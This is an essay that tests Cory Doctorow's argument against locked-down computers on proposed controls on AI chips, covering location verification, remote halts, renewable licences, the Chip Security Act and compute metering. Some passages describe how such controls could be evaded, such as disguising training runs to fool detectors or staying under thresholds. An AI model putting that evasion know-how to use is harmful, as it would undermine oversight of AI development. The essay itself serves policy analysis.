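# Cory Doctorow's "war on general-purpose computing" as an argument against controls on AI computing power

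## What Doctorow argued in 2011 and 2012

The "war on general-purpose computing" is Cory Doctorow's name for a struggle over whether a computer's owner or a distant company or government decides which programs it may run. Doctorow is a science-fiction writer and journalist who has worked for about 25 years with the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group. He presented the idea in December 2011 at the 28th Chaos Communication Congress (28C3), an annual hacker gathering, in Berlin. The following month he published it as an essay, "Lockdown", on the website Boing Boing. A general-purpose computer can run any program written for it, unlike a device built for one task. Doctorow argued that nobody knows how to build one that runs every program except a forbidden one, and that people who try end up installing spyware.

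Doctorow's examples were songs, films and game consoles. In the 2020s, opponents of AI regulation began to make much the same argument against controls on AI chips, the high-end data-centre processors that train and run large AI models. They also make it against limits on open-weight models, whose numerical parameters anyone can download, run and alter.

### Copy protection and the law behind it

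Doctorow (2011), in *The Coming War on General Computation*, began with copyright. Early software came on floppy disks, people copied the disks, and sellers responded with the first digital rights management (DRM), which is software or hardware that stops the owner of a device from using a file or program in ways the seller forbids. Some sellers put deliberate defects on the disk for the program to look for. Others supplied a dongle that had to be plugged into one of the computer's few ports, or a thick manual in which the user had to look up an answer. Doctorow said that paying customers hated these measures, because their backups no longer worked and their ports were full, and that they barely hindered pirates. Anyone with ordinary programming skills could remove the check from the program, and once bulletin boards and mailing lists had spread, only one person had to do so because everyone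 else could download the result.

By the mid-1990s, companies had become more ambitious. They hoped to sell a book for a day, or to charge different prices for the same film in neighboring countries. To do that, a seller has to control what happens to a file after handing it over. Suppose the seller encrypts a film and supplies a player program that unlocks it only on certain conditions. Doctorow said this creates two problems, because the player must decrypt the film to show it. The seller has to keep the buyer from saving the decrypted copy, and also from finding the key, which is somewhere in the player on the buyer's own machine. Some buyers will succeed anyway, so the third problem is to stop them from sharing the film. The fourth is to stop them from explaining how they got the key out, and the fifth is to stop them from publishing the key.

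The first two of these are engineering problems, but the other three concern what people pass on to each other, so the industry needed law to address them. Doctorow said this law came in 1996 with the Copyright Treaty of the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency. He said the treaty made it illegal to extract the secrets, to tell anyone how, or to host the secrets online, and created a quick procedure for removing material from the internet without a judge. This simplifies the history somewhat, because the treaty requires its members to outlaw breaking DRM, while the detailed offences and the removal procedure come from national statutes. In the United States, that statute is the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998. Laws that make it an offence to break DRM or to tell others how are called anti-circumvention laws.

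The laws did not stop copying, and Doctorow told his listeners that copying would never be harder than it was in 2011. But he said the laws did forbid people to look inside their own computers while certain programs were running, or to report what they found there.

### The four premises

Doctorow did not blame this on stupid or corrupt legislators. Most legislators know little about biochemistry or town planning either, yet they still pass workable rules on both. He said they rely on rules of thumb, and that one of the best is to ask whether a rule will work without doing serious damage elsewhere.

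Doctorow illustrated his argument with wheels and cars. Bank robbers escape on wheels, but no parliament would try to regulate wheels to stop them, because nobody knows how to make a wheel that works for honest drivers but not for robbers. Lawmakers can, however, remove one feature from a special-purpose thing such as a car. People may dispute whether a ban on hands-free phones in cars is wise, but a car without the phone is still a car. To someone who thinks of software as a feature, "make me a computer that doesn't run spreadsheets" sounds like a request to remove the phone from a car. Doctorow argued that it is more like asking for a wheel that doesn't work for bank robbers.

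He did not number his steps, but the reasoning comes to four premises:

1. No one can build a computer that runs every program but a banned one.
2. The nearest substitute is a full computer with software hidden from its owner, and the hidden software makes the machine less secure.
3. Such locks fail against determined people, and each failure brings a stricter law.
4. Copyright was only the first case. Stronger interests will ask for the same thing.

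Premise 1 relies on Turing completeness, a basic idea in computer science that Doctorow named but did not explain. A machine is "Turing complete" if it can carry out any computation that any other computer can, given enough time and memory. Such a machine needs only a few simple operations, and every program is some arrangement of them. No operation is used only for copying films, so the engineer can't block just that use by leaving an operation out.

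The strength of this claim varies across Doctorow's writings. The abstract he published for the talk says only that there is "no known" computer of the selective kind, which describes the state of engineering. *Dead canary in the coalmine*, the abstract of a later lecture, calls it "an iron law of nature". The most careful version is from early 2022, in *The battle for Ring Zero*, which distinguishes a computer that cannot run a program from one that can but refuses. Engineers routinely build the second kind, but nobody has built the first kind while keeping it general-purpose in every other respect.

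Premise 2 is about the computer that refuses to run certain programs. Doctorow said that when a company asks for an "appliance" that only plays games or streams music, engineers add software to an ordinary computer rather than build a less capable one. The software stops users from seeing what is running, installing their own programs and shutting down the ones they don't want. He called the product "a fully functional computer with spyware on it out of the box".

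Doctorow's best evidence was Sony, which by his account put a hidden installer on six million audio CDs. It loaded a rootkit, which is software that conceals itself by falsifying what the operating system reports. The program stopped attempts to read the music files and gave the computer's owner a false list of its files and processes. This fits every part of the premise, since the seller enforced its policy on the buyer's machine in secret and against the buyer's wishes. The other cases fit less well. Nintendo's 3DS, a handheld console, updated its own firmware (the built-in software that runs a device), checked whether the owner had altered the old version, and permanently disabled itself if so. That is high-handed, but it is an example of blocking the owner more than of deceiving them. He also cited UEFI, then a new standard for the software that starts a PC, which could restrict the machine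 to operating systems with an approved signature. Human rights activists feared that repressive governments would withhold signatures from any system without built-in surveillance. That was a fear about the future, and one scandal and two weaker examples are not much support for a claim as general as "digital rights management always converges on malware".

In the talk, Doctorow defined a spyware computer as one on which outsiders set policy without the user's knowledge, over the owner's objection. In the essay, Doctorow (2012) put an "or" between these two conditions, so a lock that the seller openly announces still counts if the owner cannot remove it. The 3DS easily meets this second definition, as would a great many devices whose buyers knew what they were buying. The objection to those devices has to be about control, because their buyers were not deceived.

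The claim about security came a few months later, in *The Coming Civil War over General Purpose Computing*, a talk Doctorow (2012) gave at Google that August. He argued that a facility for overruling a computer's owner is itself a security hole, because whoever hijacks it can act on the machine without the owner being able to find out. In the same talk he praised security chips, provided they report to the owner what is running and leave the decision to her. Ten years later, his *Ring Zero* post cited Apple as an example. Attackers had broken the sealed security section in eight years' worth of Apple's processors, in a way the company could not repair, and Apple had used its control over iPhones to block privacy tools in China at the government's demand. Doctorow conceded that companies and governments had rarely turned such hardware against its users. He credited politics for that, meaning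 engineers who distrusted the technology, and thought it could change.

Doctorow supported premise 3 with the history of copy protection. DRM works only while its secrets stay hidden, and one skilled attacker can expose them to everyone. When a rule fails, its backers conclude that it did not go far enough, which leads to another law. He compared lawmakers to the old lady in the nursery rhyme who swallows a spider to catch the fly, then a bird to catch the spider.

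Doctorow's example of escalating controls was the Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA), a bill then before the US Congress. According to Doctorow, it would have banned DNSSEC, a system for authenticating internet addresses, and Tor, an anonymity tool that dissidents use, because both could get around the blocking of pirate sites. He said the film industry's lobby had circulated a memo recommending the bill's methods on the grounds that they worked in Syria, China and Uzbekistan. SOPA never became law, so while it is good evidence that proposals escalate, it is poor evidence that laws do. Doctorow himself remarked that Canadian parliaments had introduced one copyright bill after another without voting on them.

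His explanation is premise 4. Copyright bills make little steady progress because few people in politics care much about copyright. Other industries and agencies matter more, and their work now runs on computers too. Radio was already an example. Regulators had always assumed that a radio's properties were fixed at the factory, but loading a new program can turn a software-defined radio from a baby monitor into an air-traffic transmitter. The US Federal Communications Commission had therefore asked for comment on whether to require locked-down computers in all such radios. Doctorow expected trouble next over self-driving cars, 3D-printed weapon parts and machines that assemble organisms. He thought all these industries and agencies would ask for a computer that runs all programs "except the ones that scare and anger us".

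### "Even freak me out"

Doctorow told the Congress that he could foresee some programs that would "even freak me out", and that he could believe people who wanted limits would find a receptive audience. But he argued that prohibiting particular instructions or messages would be "wholly ineffective as a means of prevention and remedy", for the reasons in premise 3, and that the attempt would leave everyone with rootkits on their computers and censorship on their networks. In the wheel comparison, he likewise granted that the harm could be serious, saying that even if bank robberies had brought society to the verge of collapse, no one would start with the wheels in trying to stop them.

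Doctorow's conclusion rests on two independent claims, that bans fail and that they do too much damage even where they partly succeed. He put the second most bluntly in 2022, when he judged the collateral damage "infinitely worse" than the worst problems that general-purpose computers create. The problems he had in mind were cyberattacks, fraud, blackmail, harassment and theft. Someone who thinks these computers could cause much greater harm can accept everything he says about rootkits and still reach a different conclusion. Doctorow himself allowed for some exceptions, suggesting in August 2012 that aircraft and nuclear plants might be special because inspectors already watch them so closely.

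### From films to AI models

Doctorow's 2011 list did not include AI, unless self-driving cars count. His argument can be applied to AI by replacing "copy this film" with "train this model" or "run this model". Premise 1 then becomes the claim that no one can make a chip that does every calculation except those of a banned AI model, because the model uses the same multiplications and additions as graphics and weather forecasts. The spyware computer of premise 2 becomes a chip with a hardware-enabled mechanism, a feature built into the chip or its firmware that reports on or limits the chip's use. Under premise 3, somebody will break the mechanism or train a model just under the legal threshold, and lawmakers will respond by lowering the threshold. For premise 4, governments that fear losing a war or losing control of AI are far stronger interests than Hollywood.

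Premise 1 carries over less easily to AI because it doesn't cover speed. A slow computer can run any program a fast one can, but it takes longer. The delay is short enough for copying a film but may be too long for training one of the largest AI models.

Few of the people who reason this way about AI seem to name Doctorow. The clearest link is only a thread that starts from his talk, *The ITC Wars*, on the user forum of Purism, a company that sells Linux laptops and phones. One participant agreed with Doctorow's opening and predicted that governments might soon ban software development except by an AI that "follows the rules". The participant also worried that sufficiently advanced computers will probably become dangerous at some point, which is half of the case for controls.

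Right To Compute, a campaign against legal thresholds on computing power, lists a piece by Doctorow among its resources, but the piece is about laws that stop rival products from working together. The campaign objects to President Biden's 2023 executive order (since revoked), which applied to AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and to the European Union's AI Act, which sets the threshold at 10²⁵. It argues from freedom of thought, saying that computing power extends the mind as the printing press extended speech. This is an argument about rights, so it doesn't depend on whether a perfect lock is possible.

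Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, uses language very similar to Doctorow's, though this is not a citation of him. Thierer's (2022) running online list of his own work includes a September 2023 essay on a Senate proposal that "Escalates the War on Computation". Thierer also backs "right to compute" bills in Montana and New Hampshire. In the R Street Institute's *Right to compute bills push back on AI regulation*, he says the bills are attractive because they reverse the burden of proof, treating innovators as innocent until proven guilty.

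Several writers make similar arguments without mentioning Doctorow. Of these, *AI safety regulation threatens our digital freedoms*, by the computer scientist Julian Togelius (2023), comes closest to reconstructing his full argument. Togelius writes that today's AI systems rely on large matrix multiplications, which any computer can do. He adds that researchers have repeatedly reached the same performance by quite different methods, so if a law restricts one method, they will move to another. He concludes that an effective rule would have to cover personal computing in general, and some authority would have to monitor what people run on their laptops and phones and stop whatever it currently defines as advanced AI.

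That last step includes a claim Doctorow did not need, which is that the definition of "advanced AI" will keep growing. Everyone can agree on whether a given file is a copy of a film, but "advanced AI" has no clear boundary. If its definition grows as Togelius expects, premise 3 would apply more strongly to AI than it did to copyright. However, he claims only that any AI method can run on personal devices "in principle", and that qualification matters a good deal. He also thinks there is no credible existential threat from AI, so he sees nothing to weigh against his objections to controls.

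Other writers use parts of the argument. An April 2024 post on the blog struct describes hardware-enabled mechanisms as "conceptually very similar" to DRM in design, enforcement and implementation. In *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, a blog post named after the article it attacks, Alec Muffett says he had been expecting a law limiting how much computing power people can own at home. He cites as precedent the "crypto wars" of the 1990s, when the US government tried to restrict encryption by treating it as a weapon for export.

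The most recent dispute is over Plan A, a proposal for a US-Chinese agreement to track and limit AI chips, which the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in July 2026. So many critics called it an "Orwellian dystopia" or a "global panopticon" that the blogger Scott Alexander wrote a rebuttal, Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. Some of his readers were not persuaded. One replied, "I REALLY do NOT want DRM on my hardware". Another argued premises 1 and 3 in order, without mentioning Doctorow. This reader started from Turing completeness and concluded that regulators would extend their rules to practically every computer, because chipmakers would keep designing products just outside the rules.

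### What Doctorow says about AI now

Doctorow's recent writing on AI is mostly about money and work. In 2026 he published a book, *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI*. He calls a person assisted by a machine a centaur, and a person driven by one a reverse centaur. That June he told Salon that AI was an investment bubble that had doubled in a year to $1.4 trillion, inflated by the promise of workplaces without workers. He considers the technology itself ordinary, something like a plugin for a word processor, and thinks critics who call it extraordinary are helping AI companies sell it. *Code is a liability (not an asset)* (2026), published in his newsletter Pluralistic in January, likens AI to asbestos that companies are shovelling into the walls of a high-tech society. In the newsletter he also urges the rest of the world to reduce its dependence on the United States by leaving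 American technology for open alternatives, and refers readers to his post on the Chaos Communication Congress of December 2025.

The Salon interviewer asked Doctorow about an international treaty or a moratorium on AI, and worried that such measures turn into surveillance. Doctorow said that no moratorium was needed, but he didn't use his earlier argument about general-purpose computing, although the question gave him an opening to do so. He said that if an army blows up a hospital, he wants a war crimes tribunal, whether or not an AI chose the target. He also said that the problem with machines that might start a nuclear war is the nuclear weapons. He did not mention chips or locks, and other people appear to have done most of the work of extending his argument to AI hardware.

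His estimate of the technology already looked too low that summer. Astral Codex Ten reported in July that the US government had temporarily banned Claude Fable, an AI model from Anthropic, over concerns that people could use it for hacking and terrorism. But the four premises did not depend on AI being ordinary. In 2011 Doctorow conceded that some programs would frighten him but argued that locking the computers would fail anyway.

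## Who would control an AI chip

Premise 2 claims that a locked computer runs some software its owner cannot see, and that this software makes the machine less secure. Both claims were true of Sony's rootkit. But people who want controls on AI chips have proposed several different mechanisms, and the premise fits some much better than others.

### Four mechanisms

Location verification requires the least from the owner. Each chip contains a private key, a secret number that never leaves it. The manufacturer keeps the matching public key, which can be used to check the chip's signature but not to forge it. A server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs and sends back. A valid signature shows which chip answered, and because the number was random, nobody could have prepared the answer beforehand. The server then checks how long the exchange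 took.

Suppose the round trip took 10 milliseconds. Light in optical fibre covers about 200,000 km a second, so the signal travelled at most about 2,000 km and the chip is within about 1,000 km of the server. If the server is in Singapore, the chip could be in Malaysia but not on the Chinese mainland, which is more than 2,000 km away. The true distance will usually be well under the limit, because cables take detours and equipment adds delays. An owner can make a chip look farther away by delaying its reply, but cannot make it look nearer.

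Using several landmarks together narrows the area. *The Chip Security Act*, in which the advocacy group Center for AI Safety Action Fund defends the US act of that name, puts the precision at about 50 miles. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites a figure of about 20 miles at best from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Either is usually enough to tell one country from another, but not to identify a building.

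Remote attestation lets an outsider check which software a chip is running. When the chip starts, a protected part of it computes a hash of the software, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the code. It signs the hash with the chip's private key and sends it to the outsider, who compares it with the hashes of known programs. The signed message doesn't reveal what the customer is computing. To learn that, the outsider would have to require the approved software to include a program that monitors the computation.

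A renewable licence goes further. A regulator, or the manufacturer on its behalf, signs a file that allows one specific chip to run for a set time or perform a set number of calculations. The chip checks the signature and starts a counter. When the counter runs out, the chip stops or slows down until the owner loads a new licence. The chip needs no network connection, since the owner could load the file from a memory stick.

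A chip with a remote halt runs normally until it receives a signed order to stop. Plan A includes a remote halt. An owner can block the order by unplugging the network cable, so a designer who wants a dependable halt must combine it with a licence that expires.

| Mechanism | Does the owner know of it? | Can the owner refuse? | Who holds the keys? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location verification | Yes, if the law or the contract announces it | Yes, by not answering, but this may bring an investigation or an end to supplies | The chip holds the private key; the outsider needs only the public one |
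| Remote attestation | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, but the outsider may then refuse to deal with the owner | As for location verification |
| Renewable licence | Yes, because the chip stops without one | No | The regulator or manufacturer holds the key that signs licences |
| Remote halt | Perhaps not until someone uses it | Only by disconnecting the chip | The regulator or manufacturer holds the key that signs stop orders |

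For security, the last column matters most. Someone who breaks into a landmark server learns roughly where some chips are, which could be embarrassing or even dangerous for a military data centre, but the chips keep working. Someone who steals the halt key can stop every chip that accepts it. A stolen licence key does owners less harm, because the thief can only issue more licences with it. However, anyone who disables the licensing office for long enough will also stop the chips.

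### Lockdown and certainty

Doctorow did not object to security hardware in itself. In his 2012 "civil war" talk, he described two ways to use the Trusted Platform Module, a security chip on the motherboard of most PCs. In "lockdown", the chip comes with a list of signing keys that somebody else has chosen, and the computer will only start a system signed with one of those keys. In "certainty", the owner writes the list. The chip checks the program that starts the computer, that program checks the operating system, and the operating system checks everything else. The owner gets a truthful report and can still run unsigned software.

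Doctorow came to this view after changing his mind about the module, according to the organisers' summary of an earlier delivery of the talk, *The Coming Century of War Against Your Computer* (2012). The summary also lists remote attestation among the module's functions.

Renewable licences and remote halts are plainly forms of lockdown. Location verification and attestation are harder to classify. They leave the owner free to run anything, as in certainty mode, but they give an outsider information about the chip. Doctorow remarked that "control requires knowledge", and this applies to governments as well as owners. A government that knows where a chip is can cut off the owner's supplies, even if it can't stop the chip.

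Both sides cite the iPhone, but for different reasons. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, cites the phone's block on unauthorised apps in its primer on chip mechanisms as a precedent that already works. Doctorow used the iPhone as his example of lockdown because it runs only code that Apple has approved. They agree about what the phone does, but CNAS is interested in whether such a lock is practical, and Doctorow in who sets the policy. An engineer who cites the iPhone to show that a licence is feasible also concedes that the owner would not control the chip.

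Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, already builds its data-centre chips to run only firmware it has signed. Owners can decline an update but cannot replace the firmware with their own, so today's AI chips are not in pure certainty mode either.

Doctorow's best evidence that built-in access weakens security came from Greece. Manufacturers included "lawful intercept" functions, which let the police tap calls, as standard in telephone equipment, although Greek law did not require them. In 2004 and 2005 someone who has never been identified switched the dormant function on, collected private communications from the highest level, and switched it off again. The case closely resembles a remote halt, which would also sit unused in the machine until someone with the key, or a stolen copy, sent the order. It is a poor guide to the risks of location verification, which has no dormant power for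 an intruder to take over.

Doctorow also gave the example of a 314-car robotic car park in Hoboken, New Jersey, which in 2006 kept every car locked in while its software supplier demanded a licence fee that the garage's owners disputed. The owners paid because the supplier had a strong bargaining position, though nobody had hacked anything. A government that renews chip licences every month would have the same position in any quarrel with a foreign buyer, whatever it had promised at the time of sale.

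### Nvidia, China and the Clipper chip

In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors (hidden ways into a system) in the H20, a chip it had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator pointed to calls in Washington for tracking features, but published no evidence that the H20 had a backdoor. The state broadcaster CGTN (2025) then said that the American bill "includes provisions for a remote kill switch", which overstated what the bill contained. CGTN also cited a Reuters report of tracking devices in Dell and Supermicro products. Hidden trackers fit the secrecy part of premise 2 better than anything in the bill does.

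Nvidia replied in August with a blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. The company said its chips had none of these and never should, and that building them in would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". It compared building in a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. It did not object to monitoring software that runs with the user's knowledge and consent. Nvidia's position is close to Doctorow's distinction, and it is compatible with location verification if the owner agrees to it.

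The post argued from the history of the Clipper chip, a telephone encryption chip that the National Security Agency designed and the US government introduced in 1993. The chip scrambled calls, but the government kept a copy of each chip's key, split between two agencies, so that police with legal authority could listen in. Every call carried a data field that identified the chip and let the police recover the key for that call. Few people wanted such a phone, and the government abandoned the chip.

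Nvidia describes Clipper as a system whose flaws malicious parties could exploit, but its best-known flaw hurt the police more than the caller. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that a user could forge the identifying field, because its checksum was only 16 bits long, and so get the strong encryption without the wiretap. Clipper is therefore better evidence that determined users escape controls than that controls expose users to attack, although its central store of keys was certainly a target. Greece would have been a better example of the danger Nvidia describes.

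Nvidia had a commercial reason to argue this, because it wanted to sell chips in China, where the government had just warned customers that the chips might be unsafe. Supporters of the bill add that a chipmaker earns the same from a chip whether or not it is later smuggled. The security argument could still be right, but Nvidia's later conduct suggests that it never saw location checks as the main danger. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays an interview in which Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's staff had reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this". The company's trade association had called the same measures "potentially infeasible". Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm Foster's account.

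Nvidia went further on 30 November 2026, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). It will require its free Fleet Intelligence software to be run by "neoclouds" outside the United States, which are newer cloud companies that buy AI chips and rent them out. The system covers more than 100,000 chips and estimates their location from server data and signal delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Nvidia has given no start date. The chips' owners will know about the software, but they will have to consent to it to do business with Nvidia.

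### What the Chip Security Act requires

Supporters answer the backdoor charge by citing the bill's text. The Action Fund writes that the Act "explicitly forbids" backdoors, kill switches and spyware. The bill has at least two versions, and this claim overstates the text of both.

The U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act*, as Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on exported AI chips. The department would also study further mechanisms, including "workload verification methods" and ways to "modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips, and would then have to require any it found appropriate. This version has no clause about kill switches, but it could lead to one if the department decided after the study that a way to disable chips was appropriate. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed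 Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* concluded that manufacturers would "in effect" be installing a kill switch, which skips the study and the department's decision.

A version from June 2026 is milder. Representative Bill Huizenga offered it as an amendment to the annual defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). It drops the studies of workload verification and of modifying chips. Exporters could comply through on-site audits, certificates from a trusted company or location pings that run in software or firmware. Supporters rely on a sentence near the end, under which nothing in the section "may be construed to direct the Secretary" to require a mechanism that hinders a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", or that meaningfully undermines its cybersecurity.

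That sentence means the Act does not order the Commerce Secretary to demand kill switches, but it does not forbid the Secretary to do so. The words "backdoor" and "spyware" do not appear. After a further study, the Secretary "may" require enhanced mechanisms, and the study can include any method thought appropriate for preventing unauthorised use. Supporters could fairly reply that a chip security mechanism is defined mostly as a way to show that a chip has not been diverted, which a kill switch doesn't do. A court might well agree. But if Congress wants a ban, it could easily write that "the Secretary shall not require" kill switches.

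The Action Fund also overstates how private the location data would be. It says the data would stay with companies unless they find a problem, but both versions let the Secretary verify the location of any exported chip and keep a register of each chip's location and current end-user.

The Senate version requires licensed exporters to report credible information that someone has tried to disable the mechanism or feed it false data. The House version lets the Secretary include such a requirement in the rules. Unlike anti-circumvention law, neither version makes it an offence to publish a flaw. But they don't protect independent security researchers, although the House version tells the Secretary to consult cybersecurity experts. A cloud company that lets outsiders test its chips' security might have to report the test as attempted tampering, so some companies would probably not allow such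 tests. A simple exemption for good-faith research would solve this.

The Act is close to passing but is not yet law. *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) announced the House Foreign Affairs Committee's approval of the Act on 26 March, and Rep. Bill Huizenga's office, in *UNANIMOUS*, gave the vote as 42 to 0. On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for a group of chip bills for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reported that Scott's approval was the last needed to put three of them, including this Act, into the defence bill. Congressional leaders were expected to release the final package within days, so the wording on kill switches could still change.

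### Rules that change after the sale

A location check does one thing, and a buyer can find out what it is. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG), a design from researchers including James Petrie and David Dalrymple, are a much harder case. They would put a second processor next to the AI chip, in a tamper-resistant enclosure. This "guarantee processor" would check the instructions and data going to the chip against a set of rules, and block work that broke the rules. The rules might limit the size of a training run, or require a safety test before anyone could use the finished model. Authorised parties could change the rules later by sending a signed update.

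The designers want the whole system to be open source, so anyone, including the chip's owner, could read all the code that constrains the chip. That answers the first half of premise 2. The chip would still be locked down, more completely than an iPhone is. Doctorow's word "spyware" fits the system poorly, at least as he defined it in his 2011 talk, because that definition required secrecy.

FlexHEG's flexibility is valuable because nobody knows which limits will make sense in five years, and a rule fixed in silicon today would probably be useless or a nuisance by then. But it also means the buyer agrees to rules that no one has written yet. Reading the source code doesn't help much, because it shows how the chip will enforce a rule, not what the next rule will be. Doctorow asked "how far will that creep?" about devices that their users cannot override. Whoever sets FlexHEG's rules could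 replace a rule against training dangerous models with one against competing with a favoured company, without touching the hardware.

Control of the chip then depends on who can sign an update. If one government holds the key, buyers in other countries must trust it not to abuse that power. If several rival governments must all sign, abuse requires them to agree and a thief needs every key, but any one of them can also block a sensible new rule. A right to decline updates and stay on the old rules would protect owners well, but it would stop regulators from fixing rules that had proved too loose. No arrangement of keys can give owners a real veto and also give regulators a dependable power to tighten the rules. A government that wants that power should admit that it is asking for lockdown and defend it as lockdown.

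### Owners and users

Most AI chips belong to large companies, which rent them out or use them to run services for other people. Doctorow gave two arguments for letting owners control their computers, one based on human rights and the other on property rights. His examples for the human rights argument were people whose hearing aids, artificial legs or cars are computers. These examples give little support to a company's claim to control 100,000 chips in a warehouse. The property argument does apply to such a company, but governments already restrict what firms may do with many kinds of expensive machinery. Aircraft have to be inspected, for example, and few people think this violates the airline's freedom.

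Renters have more at stake. Doctorow called the bargaining power of owners over users "total and terrifying", and said he had no obvious solution to conflicts between them. His advice about cloud computing was to keep your own computer, with its own processors and storage. This works for email, but not for a university group that needs a thousand AI chips for a month. The group will be using someone else's computers in any case, and the cloud company can already cut it off under its terms of service.

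Control over these users is growing without any lock in the chip. Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*, relays a report that Nvidia wants to know who a neocloud's customers are, and how much capacity each needs, before it allocates any chips. The article also describes a Commerce Department rule, in force since 19 November 2026, under which overseas data centres need a US licence to supply more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China. A government that can regulate the few hundred companies that rent out computing power has less need for controls built into the chips.

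The burden would fall on foreign data centres and their customers, because the June text does not direct the Secretary to apply any requirement to chips inside the United States. In 2012 Doctorow feared that Iran would admit only computers with built-in surveillance. Under the June text, the exporting country would set the condition, and would do so openly. A location ping would barely reduce a Malaysian cloud company's independence, but if the US government held a key that could halt the company's chips, it could cut off computing to every hospital and bank that rents from the company.

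Attestation could protect users from the owners of the computers they use. Doctorow imagined a customer in an internet café who restarts the computer, sets aside the café's own system and loads a trusted one, while the start-up program confirms that the café's software is not spying. Nvidia similarly sells attestation that lets customers check a rented machine before sending it confidential data. The workload verification in the 2025 Senate bill would instead let an outsider check what the customer was computing.

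## Whether chip controls would fail as DRM failed

Premise 1 is a strong argument against any chip that has to recognise a forbidden program. It is a much weaker argument against a chip that only counts how much computing it does, which is all that several of the proposed controls require. Premise 3 is the more serious threat to those controls, because a counter is also a digital lock that somebody may break.

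### Recognising a program and counting its operations

Mathematics supports premise 1 more firmly than Doctorow did. In 1951 Henry Gordon Rice proved that if some programs show a behaviour and others don't, no procedure can correctly determine for every possible program whether it shows that behaviour. Training an AI model is one such behaviour.

No detector can correctly tell, for every program, whether it trains an AI model. A program could search the whole numbers for one with some unusual property, and train a model only if it finds one. To classify this program correctly, a detector would have to work out whether the search ever ends. Any other calculation could take the place of the search, so a perfect detector could be used to tell whether any given program will finish. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do this for every program.

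Rice's theorem does not rule out a detector that is usually right, or one that blocks every program it doesn't recognise, as the iPhone does. It also doesn't apply to whether a program will perform more than 10²⁵ operations. A counter can determine that by counting operations as the program runs and stopping it at the limit. It needs no information about the program, just as an electricity meter can measure a house's consumption without information about the appliances.

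The parts for such a meter are small. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari 2026), Nvidia's H100 chip already contains counters for operations and for data sent to other chips, but engineers built them for debugging, and a determined owner could defeat them. One purpose-built design would scatter 10,000 security blocks across the chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors, which together would use about half a percent of the H100's 80 billion transistors.

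A regulator could also limit the speed of the links between chips. A large training run is split across thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so slow links would severely slow it without affecting small jobs. The US Commerce Department once asked for comments on a cap of one gigabyte a second on links outside an approved group of chips, compared with about 900 for an H100's fastest links. Ansari found no analysis of which cap would stop the largest training runs and permit legitimate supercomputing.

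The main objection is that a meter cannot distinguish AI training from a large scientific simulation. Ansari writes that power readings alone don't separate training from climate, molecular or financial modelling, and that nobody has published a false-alarm rate. A count of operations has the same weakness. Inspectors could still treat a high count as a reason to ask questions, since few organisations run thousands of AI chips for months and a weather service could show an inspector its model. Separate counters for each number format would also help, because climate models mostly use 64-bit or 32-bit numbers, while AI training mostly uses 16-bit or 8-bit ones.

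But if the regulator wants the equipment itself to spot AI training, the problem of recognition returns, and some people will try to fool the equipment. Ansari cites software that identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs when nobody was hiding anything. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) tested detection when training was hidden. Its data covered 93 training jobs, 59 of them disguised as inference or non-AI work, along with 40 inference jobs and 19 non-AI jobs. Disguised training is the right thing to test, but 19 non-AI jobs are a small sample of what scientists run. A scientist whose work is mistaken for AI training would lose an afternoon if the software only alerts an inspector, but could lose the whole experiment if it stops the chips.

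### A training run and a film

Counting is attractive because large models take so much of it. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. Two of the six produce the model's guess at the next token, and four work out how to adjust the parameters. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, roughly the recipe of Meta's Llama 3 70B from 2024, the total is:

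6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second and in practice manages perhaps 40% of that. At that rate, a training run of about 6 × 10²⁴ operations would take one chip about 500 years, or 2,000 chips three months. At $40,000 each, the price Astral Codex Ten gives, the 2,000 chips alone would cost $80 million. This run would still fall below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) puts the leading developers' training runs at more than 100,000 H100s.

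A laptop can copy a film of a few gigabytes in about a minute, and a laptop 100 times slower would still finish within two hours. The same slowdown would make the training run on the 2,000 chips take 25 years. One version of the renewable licence that Ansari describes slows chips this much, by cutting an unlicensed chip to 1% of its speed. Premise 1 doesn't cover speed, so it is not an objection to this kind of control.

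### Whether one break serves everyone

Premise 3 is an objection to chip controls if locks on chips would fail the way locks on films did. That depends on whether one person breaking a lock lets everyone get around it, whether people can copy what the lock protects, how many manufacturers have to cooperate, and whether delay counts as success.

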